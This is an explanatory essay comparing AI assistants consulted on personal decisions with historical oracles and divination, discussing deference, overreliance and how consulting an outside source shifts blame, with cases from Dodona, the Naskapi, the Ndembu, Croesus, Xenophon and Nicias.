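# Consulting AI as an oracle: deference and the shifting of responsibility

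## What does it mean to consult an oracle?

An oracle is a source that people consult as an authority even though they cannot check its answers by following its reasoning. The word also names the place or device that gives the answers. At Dodona, a sanctuary in north-western Greece, visitors asked Zeus their questions. The most important oracle among the Azande of Sudan was a poison, according to *Divination* (Espírito Santo, 2019), which draws on fieldwork from the 1920s. People fed the poison to a chicken, asked a question, and read the answer from whether the bird lived or died.

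People now bring personal questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" and uses the word "oracle" for an assistant that people treat as an all-knowing authority on such matters. AI safety researchers use the term "oracle AI" differently, to mean a system restricted to answering questions.

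### Divination

The oracles of Dodona and the Azande worked by divination, a customary way of getting answers about hidden or future matters. The anthropologist Hong (2025), in *Divination*, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the word. In the narrow sense, divination is communication with gods or spirits, as when a Greek asked Zeus about a sea voyage. In the broad sense, it is any cultural practice for getting information that is implausible as a method by current scientific standards, whether or not it involves a god. Hong's examples include a Chinese method that calculates the sex of an unborn child from the mother's age and the month of conception.

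In the broad sense, whether a practice counts as divination depends on its mechanism rather than its success rate. Guessing a baby's sex from the shape of the mother's bump does no better than chance, yet Hong would not call it divination, because a biological link between the two is at least conceivable. By the same test, an AI assistant is not a diviner, however badly it answers, because a system trained on text about careers could plausibly produce useful text about careers. It can still be an oracle, and so can a medical specialist whose reasoning the patient cannot follow.

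Writers since antiquity have also distinguished inspired from technical divination. In inspired divination, a deity gives a message directly to a person, for instance in a dream or a trance. In technical divination, somebody reads signs, such as the flight of birds or the fall of thrown shells. Plato preferred inspiration because he thought people make mistakes when they interpret signs. Espírito Santo thinks most real practices need both inspiration and skill. Both kinds of divination also present the answer as coming from outside the diviner. A medium speaks words that supposedly originate elsewhere, and a diviner who throws shells does not choose how they land. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer uses the term "ostensive detachment" for a visible demonstration that the diviner is not the author of the answer.

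Scholars disagree about why people consult diviners. Many anthropologists have stressed that divination settles disputes, props up rulers and calms worried people. Hong argues that people mostly consult diviners to find something out, and that the other benefits depend on people treating the answers as information.

### The steps of a consultation

A consultation has six steps. The inquirer, who may be a person or a body, frames a question. A procedure follows and produces an answer. Someone interprets the answer, someone acts on it, and the inquirer later explains to other people why things went as they did.

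An oracle's raw answer can need a lot of interpretation. In the basket divination of the Ndembu in Zambia, which Espírito Santo describes from Victor Turner's ethnography, the diviner asks a question and then tosses a basket of small figurines, three times in all. The raw answer is only which figurines end up on top. The diviner interprets it by fitting the figurines' general meanings to the circumstances of the client, often a family looking for the cause of an illness.

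Archaeologists at Dodona have found thousands of thin lead strips inscribed with questions to the oracle. *The Lost ‘Instructions for Use’ of the Dodonaean Lamellae* (2026) reports that the inquirers nearly always wrote these themselves. Most of the questions are personal, and many follow a formula that invites a yes or a no: "Is it better and more advantageous to do X?" Ancient accounts of the procedure mention a speaking oak, doves, lots and bronze cauldrons, but nobody can say which of these the sanctuary used.

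Some of the strips carry questions that someone might type to a chatbot today. The historian Eidinow (2007), in *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals*, lists one from the fourth or third century BCE in which the writer asks whether it would be better to work with a certain Diotimos in Megara. A man called Parmenides asks whether he will fare better if he stays at home. A badly damaged strip, apparently about moving away, has the single word "Stay" on the back, which may be the god's reply. People who frame a question this way have already made part of the decision. The man who asked about Diotimos had ruled out every other partner and every other town before he consulted Zeus.

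A person could put the modern version of this question, "Should I leave my job?", to a friend, a coin, a diviner or an AI assistant. The coin is a serious option. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) reports an experiment in which people stuck on decisions like this tossed one.

| Step | Friend | Coin | Diviner | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | May rework it: "Is it the job, or is it your boss?" | Left to the inquirer, who must get it down to two options | The inquirer brings it; the diviner may add questions | The inquirer types a sentence; the assistant tends to fill in what is missing |
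| Procedure | Talk, with years of background knowledge | A toss | Cards, shells, a basket or a trance | A computation that the inquirer cannot follow |
| Answer | An opinion, perhaps a hesitant one | Heads or tails | A sign or message, often ambiguous | Fluent text, specific to the inquirer |
| Interpretation | Shared between the two | Almost none to do | Shared, or left to the inquirer | Largely in the text already |
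| Act | The inquirer resigns or stays | The same | The same | The same, though the assistant may write the resignation letter |
| Account afterwards | "Even Anna thought I should go" | "I left it to chance" | "The signs were against staying" | "I asked ChatGPT and it said to leave" |

A coin toss can settle a choice, but the inquirer still has to do all the thinking about it and doesn't have to obey the result. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had wanted beforehand. Someone who is dismayed when the coin comes up "leave" has learned that they probably wanted to stay, and they can still do so.

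AI assistants differ most from other oracles at the interpretation step. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the value of oracles to the work that an ambiguous oracle left to the inquirer, who had to put the question into words and then notice their own reaction to the reply. They argue that the confident, highly specific answers of AI assistants leave less room for this work. Assistants also rarely ask the clarifying questions that a person would ask, so a one-line message about a job can bring back a firm recommendation based on guesses about the inquirer's savings or family. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how this affects people's judgment, so the harm they fear is a hypothesis.

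The anthropologist Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, compares predictive software with divination because both turn uncertainty into provisional certainty and rely on specialist interpreters and on trust in an opaque process. The comparison fits one of Cearns's cases well, in which a British local authority used software to draw up risk profiles of children for social workers to read. It fits a conversation with a chatbot at home less well, because no specialist interprets the answer for the person who will act on it.

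How much of a decision the inquirer hands over depends on the request as well as the source. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between asking the assistant to be a "decision-maker" and asking it to be a "strategist". Someone who types "Should I leave my job?" is asking for a decision, while someone who types "What are my options if I'm unhappy at work, and what might each one lead to?" is asking for material to use in making their own choice.

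### Offloading, deference, overreliance and blame

Decision offloading means letting another source make a choice or judgment that would otherwise be one's own. A person who tosses a coin to decide about a job and follows the result has offloaded that decision, without believing that a coin toss can provide knowledge about careers.

That belief is the mark of deference, which means adopting a source's answer because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons for it. An inquirer can defer on a point of fact without offloading the decision. For example, someone might accept the assistant's statement that their notice period is one month, spend a week deciding whether to resign, and then resign. An inquirer can also take advice without deferring, as when an assistant supplies two pages of reasons for leaving and the inquirer weighs them and finds them good.

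If the contract in the desk drawer gives the notice period as three months, the same inquirer has also overrelied. Overreliance is following a source's answer when one's own judgment or another available check would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, because a person may follow a machine's answer without trusting it, merely to save time. Researchers usually detect overreliance by counting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This approach works for a notice period but works badly for the question of whether to leave, because that question has no established correct answer and a person who leaves never finds out how staying would have gone.

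Blame shifting is moving the blame for a choice from the person who made it to someone or something else. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance typically arises without any intention to offload responsibility, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Blame shifting can also occur when the source had no influence on the choice. For example, a person can make up their mind before asking the assistant and still tell their family that the AI recommended it.

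Whether such an account works depends on its audience, which includes the inquirer. Felt responsibility is how far people regard an outcome as their own doing. Attributed responsibility is how far others hold them answerable, which researchers measure by blame, punishment or liability. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a safety-critical task while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one possible action. Those with a single option felt less morally responsible if a crash followed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than the other participants did.

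The responsibility people attribute to someone does not always match how much they punish them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated decision-makers as slightly less responsible when they had followed a human's advice than when they had followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that an AI user can say both "I only used a tool" and "it was my decision", and the person who resigned on an assistant's advice could say both too.

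### When deferring is reasonable

Deference can still be reasonable. We believe a thermometer without working out the temperature ourselves. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski uses such ordinary cases to build a general defence of belief on authority. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, Baril explains that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons instead of being added to them. That reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the thermometer had shown ten degrees lower, I would have had the same reason to believe that reading. I am justified in deferring when I have carefully judged that I will do better by believing the authority than by working the matter out alone.

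A numerical example illustrates the argument from track records. Suppose a source is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the inquirer alone is right on 70, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the source will be right on 27 of those. An inquirer who always follows the source scores 90, one who overrules it in half the disagreements, chosen at random, scores 80, and one who always overrules it scores 70. Overruling the source lowers the score unless the inquirer can tell which seven disagreements the source got wrong, in which case the inquirer could score 97.

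That possibility is the opening for the philosopher Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Lange accepts that some AI systems have earned authority in their fields, but argues that their answers should count as weighty evidence alongside the inquirer's own reasons. Complete replacement is riskier with AI than with human experts, on this view, because a good record makes the system look infallible and its errors come without the hesitation or visible confusion that might give a person away. A doctor who drops a diagnosis in favour of an unexplained output has also lost the reasons for the old belief and gained none for the new one. (That last point applies more to a diagnostic system that returns a bare verdict than to a chat assistant, which will offer reasons on request, though they need not be the ones that produced its answer.)

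Lange's rule is to defer to a system with an established advantage unless the question is outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person asking knows something relevant that the system probably did not take into account.

The job question runs into at least two of these. An assistant may be reliable on employment law or typical salaries, and deferring to it on those can be sensible. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish its record on whether a particular person should leave a particular job. The person asking will also nearly always know things they left out of the message, such as how they feel on Sunday evenings. Baril doubts that even a perfect record would settle the matter, because on important questions, especially moral and religious ones, reaching a belief through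 one's own understanding of the reasons may be part of living well, and an authority cannot do that for anyone.

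## How does divination separate a decision from the people who make it?

In divination, something other than a person's judgment appears to produce the answer, in front of the people it affects. The answer may come from a cracked bone, for example, which has no family or property interests in the outcome. Anthropologists disagree about why this matters. Functional accounts, which explain a custom by its effects on a group, hold that divination helps people to vary their hunting, settle quarrels or make a choice without anyone taking the blame. Hong defends the rival account that people consult diviners mainly to find something out.

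### Burnt bones and caribou

A famous functional account of divination concerns the Naskapi, who hunted caribou in Labrador and northern Quebec. To decide where to go, a hunter heated an animal's shoulder blade until it cracked and blackened, then read the marks as rivers, lakes, trails and animals. *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), a blog post quoting Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, adds that the hunters decided in advance how to orient the bone and read it as a kind of map.

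In 1957 Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that this worked, though not for the reason the hunters gave. The computer scientist Shallit quotes the argument at length in *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures*. Animals grow wary and quick to escape when people hunt them too often, and hunters who keep to a regular pattern are therefore easy to avoid. They would do better without a pattern, but people find it very hard to act at random even when they try. The cracks in a bone almost certainly have nothing to do with where earlier hunts succeeded, so a hunter who follows them breaks the pattern without intending to.

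Suppose caribou hunters choose between two valleys and succeed whenever they pick the one the herd is in. If they go east 70% of the time, a herd that has learned to stay in the west will meet them on only 30% of hunts. If they follow a bone that points east half the time, they succeed on 50% of hunts wherever the herd stays, and no other mix guarantees them as much. The bone helps only by making the hunters' choice independent of their habits, since it contains no information about the caribou.

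Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?*, rejected almost every step of this argument. They argued that the hunters did not randomize, that caribou populations do not rise and fall with human hunting, and that no cross-cultural evidence shows random devices making people's search for food random. They also argued that people manipulate divination, openly or not, so that personal choice still affects the result. The point about populations seems the least damaging, since Moore's argument depends on the animals avoiding hunters, not on their dying out. The point about manipulation is much harder to answer. Even Frank Speck, the ethnographer whom Shallit quotes on the practice, credited the reading of the marks to the "cunning and ingeniousness of the practitioner". A hunter who has to decide whether a smudge is a lake or a mountain can easily read the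 marks as showing the valley they already had in mind.

Settling this would require records of where the bones pointed, where the hunters then went and where they had gone before. Without them, we don't know whether the effect Moore explains occurred. But even if the bones did not change where the hunters went, the hunters could still have attributed the decision to the bones rather than to one of themselves.

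### The house site and the returned token

George Park's *Divination and Its Social Contexts* (1963) describes an effect of this kind. His example, which Hong summarizes, is the choice of a site for a new house, which affects the whole family network because the builder must either stay among kin or move away. If a man announces that he is moving to the far side of the valley, his brothers will ask what they did wrong. A diviner who picks that site gives the man a reason for going that is not a complaint about anybody. In Park's phrase, the diviner gives a "legitimating sanction" to a rearrangement that people would otherwise find very difficult to approve.

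Park's account can apply even when the clients expect the answer. The Ndembu diviners whom Victor Turner studied watched their clients' responses for clues to tensions within the group, and worked towards a decision that most of the clients already favoured. The group heard its own opinion without any member having to be the one to voice it.

Hong quotes the ethnographer Holleman on an extreme example of this separation among the Shona of Zimbabwe. After an illness or a death, the head of a kin group might require every woman in the village to hand over something of her own, such as a string of beads. The diviner sent back only the token of the woman he found guilty, and the women gathered to identify it. The woman who recognized it as hers knew that she now counted as a witch and could not expect to stay. Nobody in the village had named her, and she was the first person to connect the verdict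 with herself.

By the 1970s, anthropologists wrote about decisions and blame so routinely that Werbner (1973), in *The Superabundance of Understanding*, complained that they were paying less attention to how people talk at different kinds of séance. Werbner studied the Kalanga of Botswana, who divined at home in a stylized form of speech, with only kin and neighbours present. These sessions are hard to reconcile with the view that divination works by bringing in a disinterested outsider, because everyone in the room had a stake in the family's affairs. Anything that separated the answer from the speakers had to come from the divining shells, the wording or the procedure.

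### Statements without a speaker

In his 1987 paper *Meaning without intention*, the linguist John Du Bois used divination to question a common theory of language. The philosopher Paul Grice had defined meaning in terms of intention. Roughly, what I mean by a remark is what I intend you to understand by recognizing that I intend it. On this view, a meaningful statement needs a speaker who intends something by it. But divination seems to produce meaningful statements that no human intended.

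In the Yoruba method of sixteen cowries, the diviner throws sixteen shells, counts how many land with the mouth upward, and recites verses that tradition attaches to that number. The client understands the verses and may act on them. The diviner recites the verses but did not compose them or choose the number that determined them. A believer may say that a god chose the number, but nobody present is the author of the message.

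When one person accuses another, listeners consider the accuser's motives. A man whose neighbour tells him that his cousin's wife is making him ill will wonder whether it is true and why the neighbour is telling him. The neighbour may have quarrelled with the cousin. If the same claim comes from a throw of shells, the man has no accuser to suspect or be angry with.

Pascal Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, builds a general explanation on this difference. Boyer wants to explain why people find divination persuasive, and why many small-scale societies require it for important collective decisions. The explanation has three steps:

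1. The procedure provides ostensive detachment: everyone can see that the diviner did not make up the answer.
2. People therefore assume that nobody's interests have shaped the answer, or at least that interests have shaped it less than they shape what neighbours and relatives say. This gives divination an advantage as a source of information, and the advantage grows when a finding will help some people and hurt others.
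3. The answer also gives everyone a single version of events to agree on. Boyer calls it a focal point, a term from game theory for an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Agreeing costs almost everyone very little.

Boyer's essay for general readers, *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, gives an example from fieldwork in a Central African village. One man had felt exhausted for a long time, and a married woman had suffered several miscarriages. Both had already seen Western-style physicians, and everybody accepted that something in their bodies was not working properly. They still wanted to know why this had happened to them, and why now. In a village that believes in witchcraft, the answer is likely to be that another person caused it, so anyone who gives that answer makes an enemy.

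The same essay compares politicians who say they are "following the science" with people who consult diviners. Both present a decision as something nobody chose. Boyer objects that science is a human process of debate and judgment, so politicians who invoke it this way hide that judgment, including their own.

Detachment cannot fully explain why people believe diviners. It removes the suspicion that somebody has slanted the answer, but it gives no reason to think the answer is true. A roulette wheel is at least as detached as a throw of cowries, yet nobody uses one to find out who has bewitched them. People must also think the cowries have some connection with the facts.

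### Ten households and a path

An answer without an author can be worth having even when it contains no information. In an invented example, a flood has washed away the path that ten households use to reach the river. A new path must cross either the upper field or the lower one. If all ten households accept one route, each gains 5 overall, including the family that gives up a strip of its field. But that family and its friends will resent whoever suggested the route, and the proposer will lose 8 in help and favours.

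| What happens | Household that proposes or asks | Each of the other nine | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One household proposes a route | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 | 42 |
| Each household pays 1 for a diviner, whose shells pick a route | 4 | 4 | 40 |

A proposal would make the village 42 better off but leave the proposer 3 worse off, so every household keeps quiet and the path stays closed. The other nine households could each pay the proposer 1 to speak, which would turn the loss of 3 into a gain of 6. But in a village, people would think the proposer had been bought, and they might resent everyone who paid as well as the proposer.

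The shells solve the problem because they leave the offended family with nobody to resent. Once the answer is known, a household that expects the other nine to accept it should accept it too, since it would lose the 5 by holding out. The same would be true if the shells had pointed to the other field, because the village needs to agree on a route more than it needs a particular one.

Accuracy hardly matters here. Suppose one of the two routes will stay dry in the next flood, and choosing it is worth a further 2 to each household. An experienced elder can pick the dry route nine times out of ten. If the elder speaks, the elder's household can expect 5 + (0.9 × 2) − 8 = −1.2, so the elder says nothing. The shells pick the dry route half the time, and each household can expect 5 + (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 5. The village does far better following the shells than it did when nobody spoke, even though the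 elder is a better judge of floods.

The separation does not have to be perfect either. Someone must still fetch the diviner, and the offended family may suspect that this person arranged the result. If *s* is the probability that the family blames the person who asked, and we ignore the chance of a dry path, that person can expect 4 − 8*s*, which is above zero as long as *s* is below one half. A village can therefore have real doubts about its diviner and still find the diviner useful. If most people come to believe that the diviner takes instructions, the resentment returns to whoever made the request, and the households face their original problem again. Some societies brought in diviners from elsewhere, which would have helped to reduce that suspicion.

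The example is a favorable case because even the family that loses land is better off overall. By contrast, a woman whose beads come back from the diviner loses her home and perhaps her marriage. She has every reason to reject the verdict, and it stands only because the others enforce it. Boyer writes that agreement does little harm to "almost all participants", but the exception may be the person whose loss keeps the peace for everyone else.

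### People who want to know

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, think that accounts like Park's mistake the social effects of divination for the reason people consult diviners. In their view, a villager asks a diviner where the cattle have gone in order to find them.

The anthropologist Martin Holbraad has objected that if divination is a technique for gaining information, it is "an astonishingly bad one". Hong and Henrich agree that it doesn't work, but they argue that people may still be using it to seek information, just as doctors bled their patients for centuries to try to cure them.

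Their evidence is partly that people repeat consultations. The historian Lisa Raphals, whom they cite, found that Greek generals went on repeating the procedure after the omens were good, when a commander who wanted only to raise morale should have stopped. A Nupe diviner in Nigeria explained throwing the shells again by asking, "when you are told something important once only, do you believe it?" The Tiv, also in Nigeria, wanted at least four signs to agree. In Taiwan, worshippers who throw divining blocks usually need three positive results in a row, which would happen by chance one time in eight if half of all throws came up positive. The Azande checked the death of one chicken against the survival of another.

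Hong and Henrich also did four months of fieldwork with Yi and Wa villagers in south-western China, where sick people often ask a diviner which animal to sacrifice to the spirit responsible. Among the Yi, the diviner stirs an egg yolk into a bowl of water and reads the bubbles. A client who doubts the answer takes it to a second diviner for what the villagers call "evidence". The second diviner asks whether, say, a chicken will satisfy the spirit, then burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are bad, the client starts again.

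Of 76 villagers interviewed, 96% thought some diviners were better than others. All 16 who discussed seeing several diviners compared it to getting advice from several doctors. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never. Many villagers preferred modern medicine where they could get it, because it seemed to work and because a scan lets a doctor see what is wrong. This suggests they treated divination as a diagnostic test, which a better test could replace, rather than as a ritual for keeping the peace.

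The repeated consultations are weaker evidence than they first appear, because their value as evidence depends on when people stop. The Yi client stops at the first good sign, as would someone who was looking for permission. Each failed round can bring a different animal, in which case the client is testing a new candidate rather than asking the same question until the answer is yes. But the animals differ in price. If clients accept a chicken after one good sign but want three before they will give up a pig, the procedure also helps protect the household's budget.

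One of Hong's best cases can also support either side. The ethnographer Suzette Heald describes a schoolboy among the Gisu of Uganda, whom she calls Charles, who went to a diviner about an illness. The diviner suggested ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft by a woman related to Charles as a "mother", and listed several common women's names. Charles rejected them all. He later admitted that he had suspected witchcraft himself and that one of the names was a real possibility, but he wanted the diviner to tell him. Heald and Hong read this as a test of the diviner's skill, and it probably was. But if Charles had said yes to the name, he would also have helped to make the accusation, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether he cared more about avoiding that or about testing the diviner.

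Cases from war and politics support their further claim that divination's social effects depend on belief. A Greek general could use omens to time an attack only because his soldiers thought that entrails carried messages from the gods. Hong adds a case from Han dynasty China, where Mars close to the star Antares was a terrible sign for a ruler. In 7 BCE somebody fabricated a report of it, and the emperor forced his chancellor to take responsibility by killing himself. Modern calculations show that Mars was nowhere near Antares that year. The false report had this effect because people took such signs seriously.

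This argument holds for armies and emperors, but not for every decision. Football captains accept a coin toss without believing that it shows who deserves to kick off, and courts draw jurors by lot. To share out a burden or choose between two acceptable paths, people need only believe that nobody fixed the result. That belief isn't enough to settle a question of fact. A village that regarded the shells as a coin toss might still use them to choose a path, but could hardly use them to determine who had made a child ill. Accusations are central to Boyer's account, and for these Hong and Henrich are correct that the social effect requires people to think the answer is true.

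### Why failed predictions do not end belief

Hong and Henrich argue that people who use divination to get accurate answers do notice when it fails, but draw the wrong conclusions. They blame an error in the procedure, a neglected ritual or a poor diviner, and rarely the method itself.

Many of the successes also really happened. Most minor illnesses pass, and a guess about the sex of an unborn child is right about half the time. A Yi villager who says that divination and magic work 64% of the time may be accurately reporting how often people recover after a sacrifice, but is wrong to ignore how often they would have recovered without one.

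To see how such errors might persist for generations, Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation. Each simulated person holds a belief about how often a method works, based on amounts of favourable evidence, α, and unfavourable evidence, β. The average estimate is α/(α + β), so someone with 3 units in favour and 1 against expects success 75% of the time. People update their beliefs from their own experience, what others report and what they see others do. They use the method when their estimate of its success, multiplied by the benefit, is greater than the cost. In the runs that follow, the method actually succeeded 10% of the time.

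Some of the overestimate came from what people initially found plausible. When the researchers set the initial favourable evidence at 1, 10 and 20 units, the average belief settled at 11%, 22% and 34% respectively. The error persisted despite experience, because each new generation began with the same assumptions and had to learn everything again.

People also believed in the method more because some failures went unreported. Out of 100 consultations with this method, 10 succeed and 90 fail. If people keep quiet about 60% of the failures, their neighbours hear of 10 successes and 36 failures, and the method seems to work 22% of the time. Diviners have a reason to advertise their successes, and a client in a devout village may not want to cast doubt.

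People also misread each other's behavior. Suppose a consultation costs 1 and a cure is worth 10. Consulting a diviner then makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of a cure above 10%. A desperate parent who puts it at 15% will pay, and so will a firm believer who puts it at 90%. Neighbors who see both pay may conclude that both are convinced. This effect was small in the simulation, where average belief was about 9% when the benefit was five times the cost and about 14% when it was ten or twenty times.

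The simulation shows that these errors could sustain a useless method, but not that they sustained divination among the Yi or anyone else. Hong and Henrich use it to argue, against Boyer, that belief may not need a feature such as ostensive detachment to get started. Even simulated people who began as sceptics could come to overestimate the method, especially when the benefits were large and they gave great weight to what others did. That is a fair point about private troubles. But the simulated people consult only about their own problems, and the results don't anger anyone else, so the simulation doesn't address Boyer's other question of why groups insist on divination before they act together.

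### What would tell the two views apart

The view that people use divination to get information is largely compatible with the view that it serves a social function. A woman may sincerely want to know who is making her ill and also be glad that she didn't have to name him. Hong does not deny the social effects, and says only that belief comes first. Boyer has complained that scholars explain divination by "everything one could think of, except as an attempt to acquire accurate information". In his account, detachment makes an answer more believable, and people agree more easily on an answer they believe, so the social effect results from the search for information.

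The remaining dispute about motive is whether people would still consult a diviner if they had nothing to learn, or if they had nobody to offend. People do consult diviners when there is nobody to offend, asking about lost cattle or the sex of an unborn child, where a wrong answer is a nuisance but accuses no one. Hong and Henrich's account easily explains such questions, while Park's explains little about them.

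The other half requires a case in which people already know the answer. Before a séance, a fieldworker could ask each household in confidence what it thinks the diviner will find and how sure it is. If nearly everyone gives the same name and they still pay for the séance, they are buying something other than information. Turner's report that Ndembu diviners moved towards the majority's view suggests that such cases exist, though he inferred this from the diviners' methods, not from a private poll. Someone who thinks people consult diviners for information could still reply that people who are fairly sure often want confirmation, as patients do.

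Access to better medicine provides a rougher test. Yi villagers who can get a scan often prefer it to egg-yolk divination, as the information-seeking view predicts. The sick people in Boyer's village had seen physicians but still asked why the illness had happened to them. They may have needed a finding the whole village would accept, or they may have wanted a fact that physicians do not offer.

A theft with an eyewitness would better show whether people consult a diviner to learn the facts or to avoid being responsible for an accusation. Everybody in the village knows that the witness is a far better source than any shell, but the witness is also an identifiable person with a family and a history with the accused. We would expect people to go to the witness if they mainly want the facts, but to listen to the witness in private and then send for the diviner if they need an accusation that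 can't be attributed to anyone in the village.

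## Who was blamed when an oracle's advice turned out badly?

When a village uses shells to choose the route of a path, nobody can resent a neighbour for the choice. But if the path collapses and somebody dies, people will want to know who should have prevented it, and they may no longer accept "the shells chose" as an answer. Greek, Roman and Chinese writers described several disasters that followed a consultation or a sign, and somebody was blamed for each one, though almost never the god.

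Most of these stories took their present form long after the events, and some may have come from people with an interest in who was blamed. They are better evidence of who ancient writers thought deserved the blame than of exactly what happened.

### Blaming the inquirer

In about 546 BCE the Persians conquered Lydia, a rich kingdom in what is now western Turkey, and captured its king, Croesus. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Croesus had asked two oracles, chosen after a test of several, whether to attack Persia and whether to look for allies. Both answered that he would destroy a great empire if he sent an army, and advised him to make friends with the strongest of the Greeks. Croesus was so pleased that he gave the people of Delphi two gold coins each. He then attacked Persia and lost his own empire.

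As a prisoner, Croesus got the Persian king's permission to complain to the oracle. In Herodotus's account, he sent some Lydians to Delphi to lay his fetters on the temple threshold and ask whether the god felt no shame. The priestess replied that Croesus was paying for the crime of his ancestor Gyges, who had murdered the king and taken the throne. Apollo could not overrule the Fates, she said, but he had delayed the fall of the Lydian capital by three years and saved Croesus from burning. She added that the prophecy had been correct, and that Croesus should blame himself for not sending again to ask whose empire the god meant. When Croesus heard this, he agreed that the fault was his.

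Croesus accepted the blame too easily. As Arieti notes in a modern commentary, the oracle's answer was less ambiguous than the priestess claimed. A king about to ruin his own empire has no use for allies, so the prophecy and the advice to find allies could hardly suggest anything but victory when taken together. The priestess's defence also seems inconsistent. If the Fates had already decided that Lydia would fall because of Gyges, it is hard to see how a second question could have saved it.

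Croesus lost his throne as punishment for Gyges's seizure of power, which Delphi itself had approved. Herodotus reports that the Lydians took up arms when Gyges seized power, and that the two sides then agreed to let the oracle decide whether he was king. The oracle confirmed him but added that vengeance would come in the fifth generation, that of Croesus. Gyges sent Delphi a great quantity of silver and gold.

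Herodotus wrote about a century after the fall of Lydia and reports the priestess's reply as something people said. He names the people of Delphi as his source for a different story, about Croesus's father. If they also told him about the priestess's reply, the explanation of why the oracle was not at fault came from the oracle's own town.

The reply, whoever composed it, relies on the ambiguity of the oracle's answer. Cheng and colleagues value ambiguous answers because they leave the inquirer to do some thinking. But an inquirer who has to interpret the answer can also take all of the blame, since there will usually be another reading on which the oracle was right.

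Xenophon, an Athenian follower of Socrates, kept responsibility for a decision by the way he phrased his question to the oracle. In 401 BCE a friend invited him to join an expedition under Cyrus, a Persian prince with the same name as Croesus's conqueror. In *Anabasis*, Xenophon says Socrates worried that Athens might hold this against Xenophon, because people believed Cyrus had helped Sparta in its war with Athens. Socrates told him to consult Delphi, but Xenophon asked only which gods to sacrifice to for a successful journey and a safe return. Socrates criticized him for deciding on his own to go and then asking the god only how best to do it, but said that since he had asked the question that way, he must do as Apollo said.

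The expedition was a rebellion against the Persian king, which Cyrus had hidden from nearly all the Greeks. Cyrus died in battle, the Persians seized the Greek generals, and the army was more than a thousand miles from home. Xenophon tells the Delphi story at this point in the book. He says he had been misled about the expedition, but he doesn't complain about the oracle, and he had little ground to, because Apollo had only answered a question about sacrifices.

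Dorion, in *The Reception and Interpretation of Xenophon's Discussion with Socrates in the Anabasis*, writes that Xenophon seems at first glance to want to get around both Socrates and the oracle. But Xenophon is our only witness, and he would have left out Socrates' rebuke if he had merely wanted to use Apollo as an excuse. The rebuke also helps Socrates, whom the Athenians executed in 399 BCE on charges that included corrupting the young. It makes clear that he did not send a follower to serve a friend of Sparta.

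Later in the march, the sacrifices kept producing unfavorable omens for departure, and some soldiers said Xenophon had persuaded the soothsayer to report this because he wanted to found a city on the spot. In response, Xenophon invited anyone to attend the next day's sacrifice and any soothsayer in the army to help inspect the animals. He could leave the decision to the sacrifice only if the soldiers believed he hadn't arranged the result.

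### Blaming the interpreters

In 415 BCE the Athenians voted to invade Sicily. Nicias, one of the generals they put in charge, had argued against it. Two years later the siege of Syracuse was failing, and his fellow general Demosthenes wanted to withdraw, but Nicias refused to do so without a vote from Athens. Part of his reason, according to Thucydides in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), was some hope that Syracuse would run out of money. But Nicias also expected the voters at home to believe the first clever speaker who attacked him. He thought the soldiers who were demanding to leave would claim, once they were safe, that their generals had taken bribes, and he said he would rather die fighting than face such charges.

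As conditions got worse, Nicias agreed to leave, and the fleet was ready to sail when the moon was eclipsed. Most of the soldiers now urged the generals to wait. The soothsayers prescribed a delay of "thrice nine days", and Nicias would not even discuss leaving until that time had passed. Thucydides adds that the Syracusans heard of the plan to leave and pressed their attack. With 76 ships they defeated an Athenian fleet of 86, and the expedition ended in the loss of almost the whole army.

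Thucydides says Nicias was rather too fond of divination. He does not suggest that the eclipse suited Nicias by giving him a reason to stay that nobody could call cowardice or treason. Marinatos (2022), in *A Note on the Theiasmos of Nicias in Thucydides*, thinks Thucydides is objecting more narrowly to Nicias siding with the seers on a question of strategy, which was a general's business. On this reading, Nicias probably sided with them because an open quarrel between general and seers could wreck the army's morale, and a mutiny at Syracuse would have been fatal. Marinatos also notes that when Nicias spoke against the expedition in Athens, he argued from cost and risk and never mentioned an omen, which would be odd for a man ruled by omens.

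When the news reached Athens, people at first refused to believe it. Then they turned on the politicians who had promoted the expedition, "just as if they had not themselves voted it", in the words of Thucydides. They were also furious with the soothsayers and reciters of oracles who had led them to expect victory. Thucydides does not mention any anger at the men who had read the eclipse, whose advice had stopped the army from leaving Sicily.

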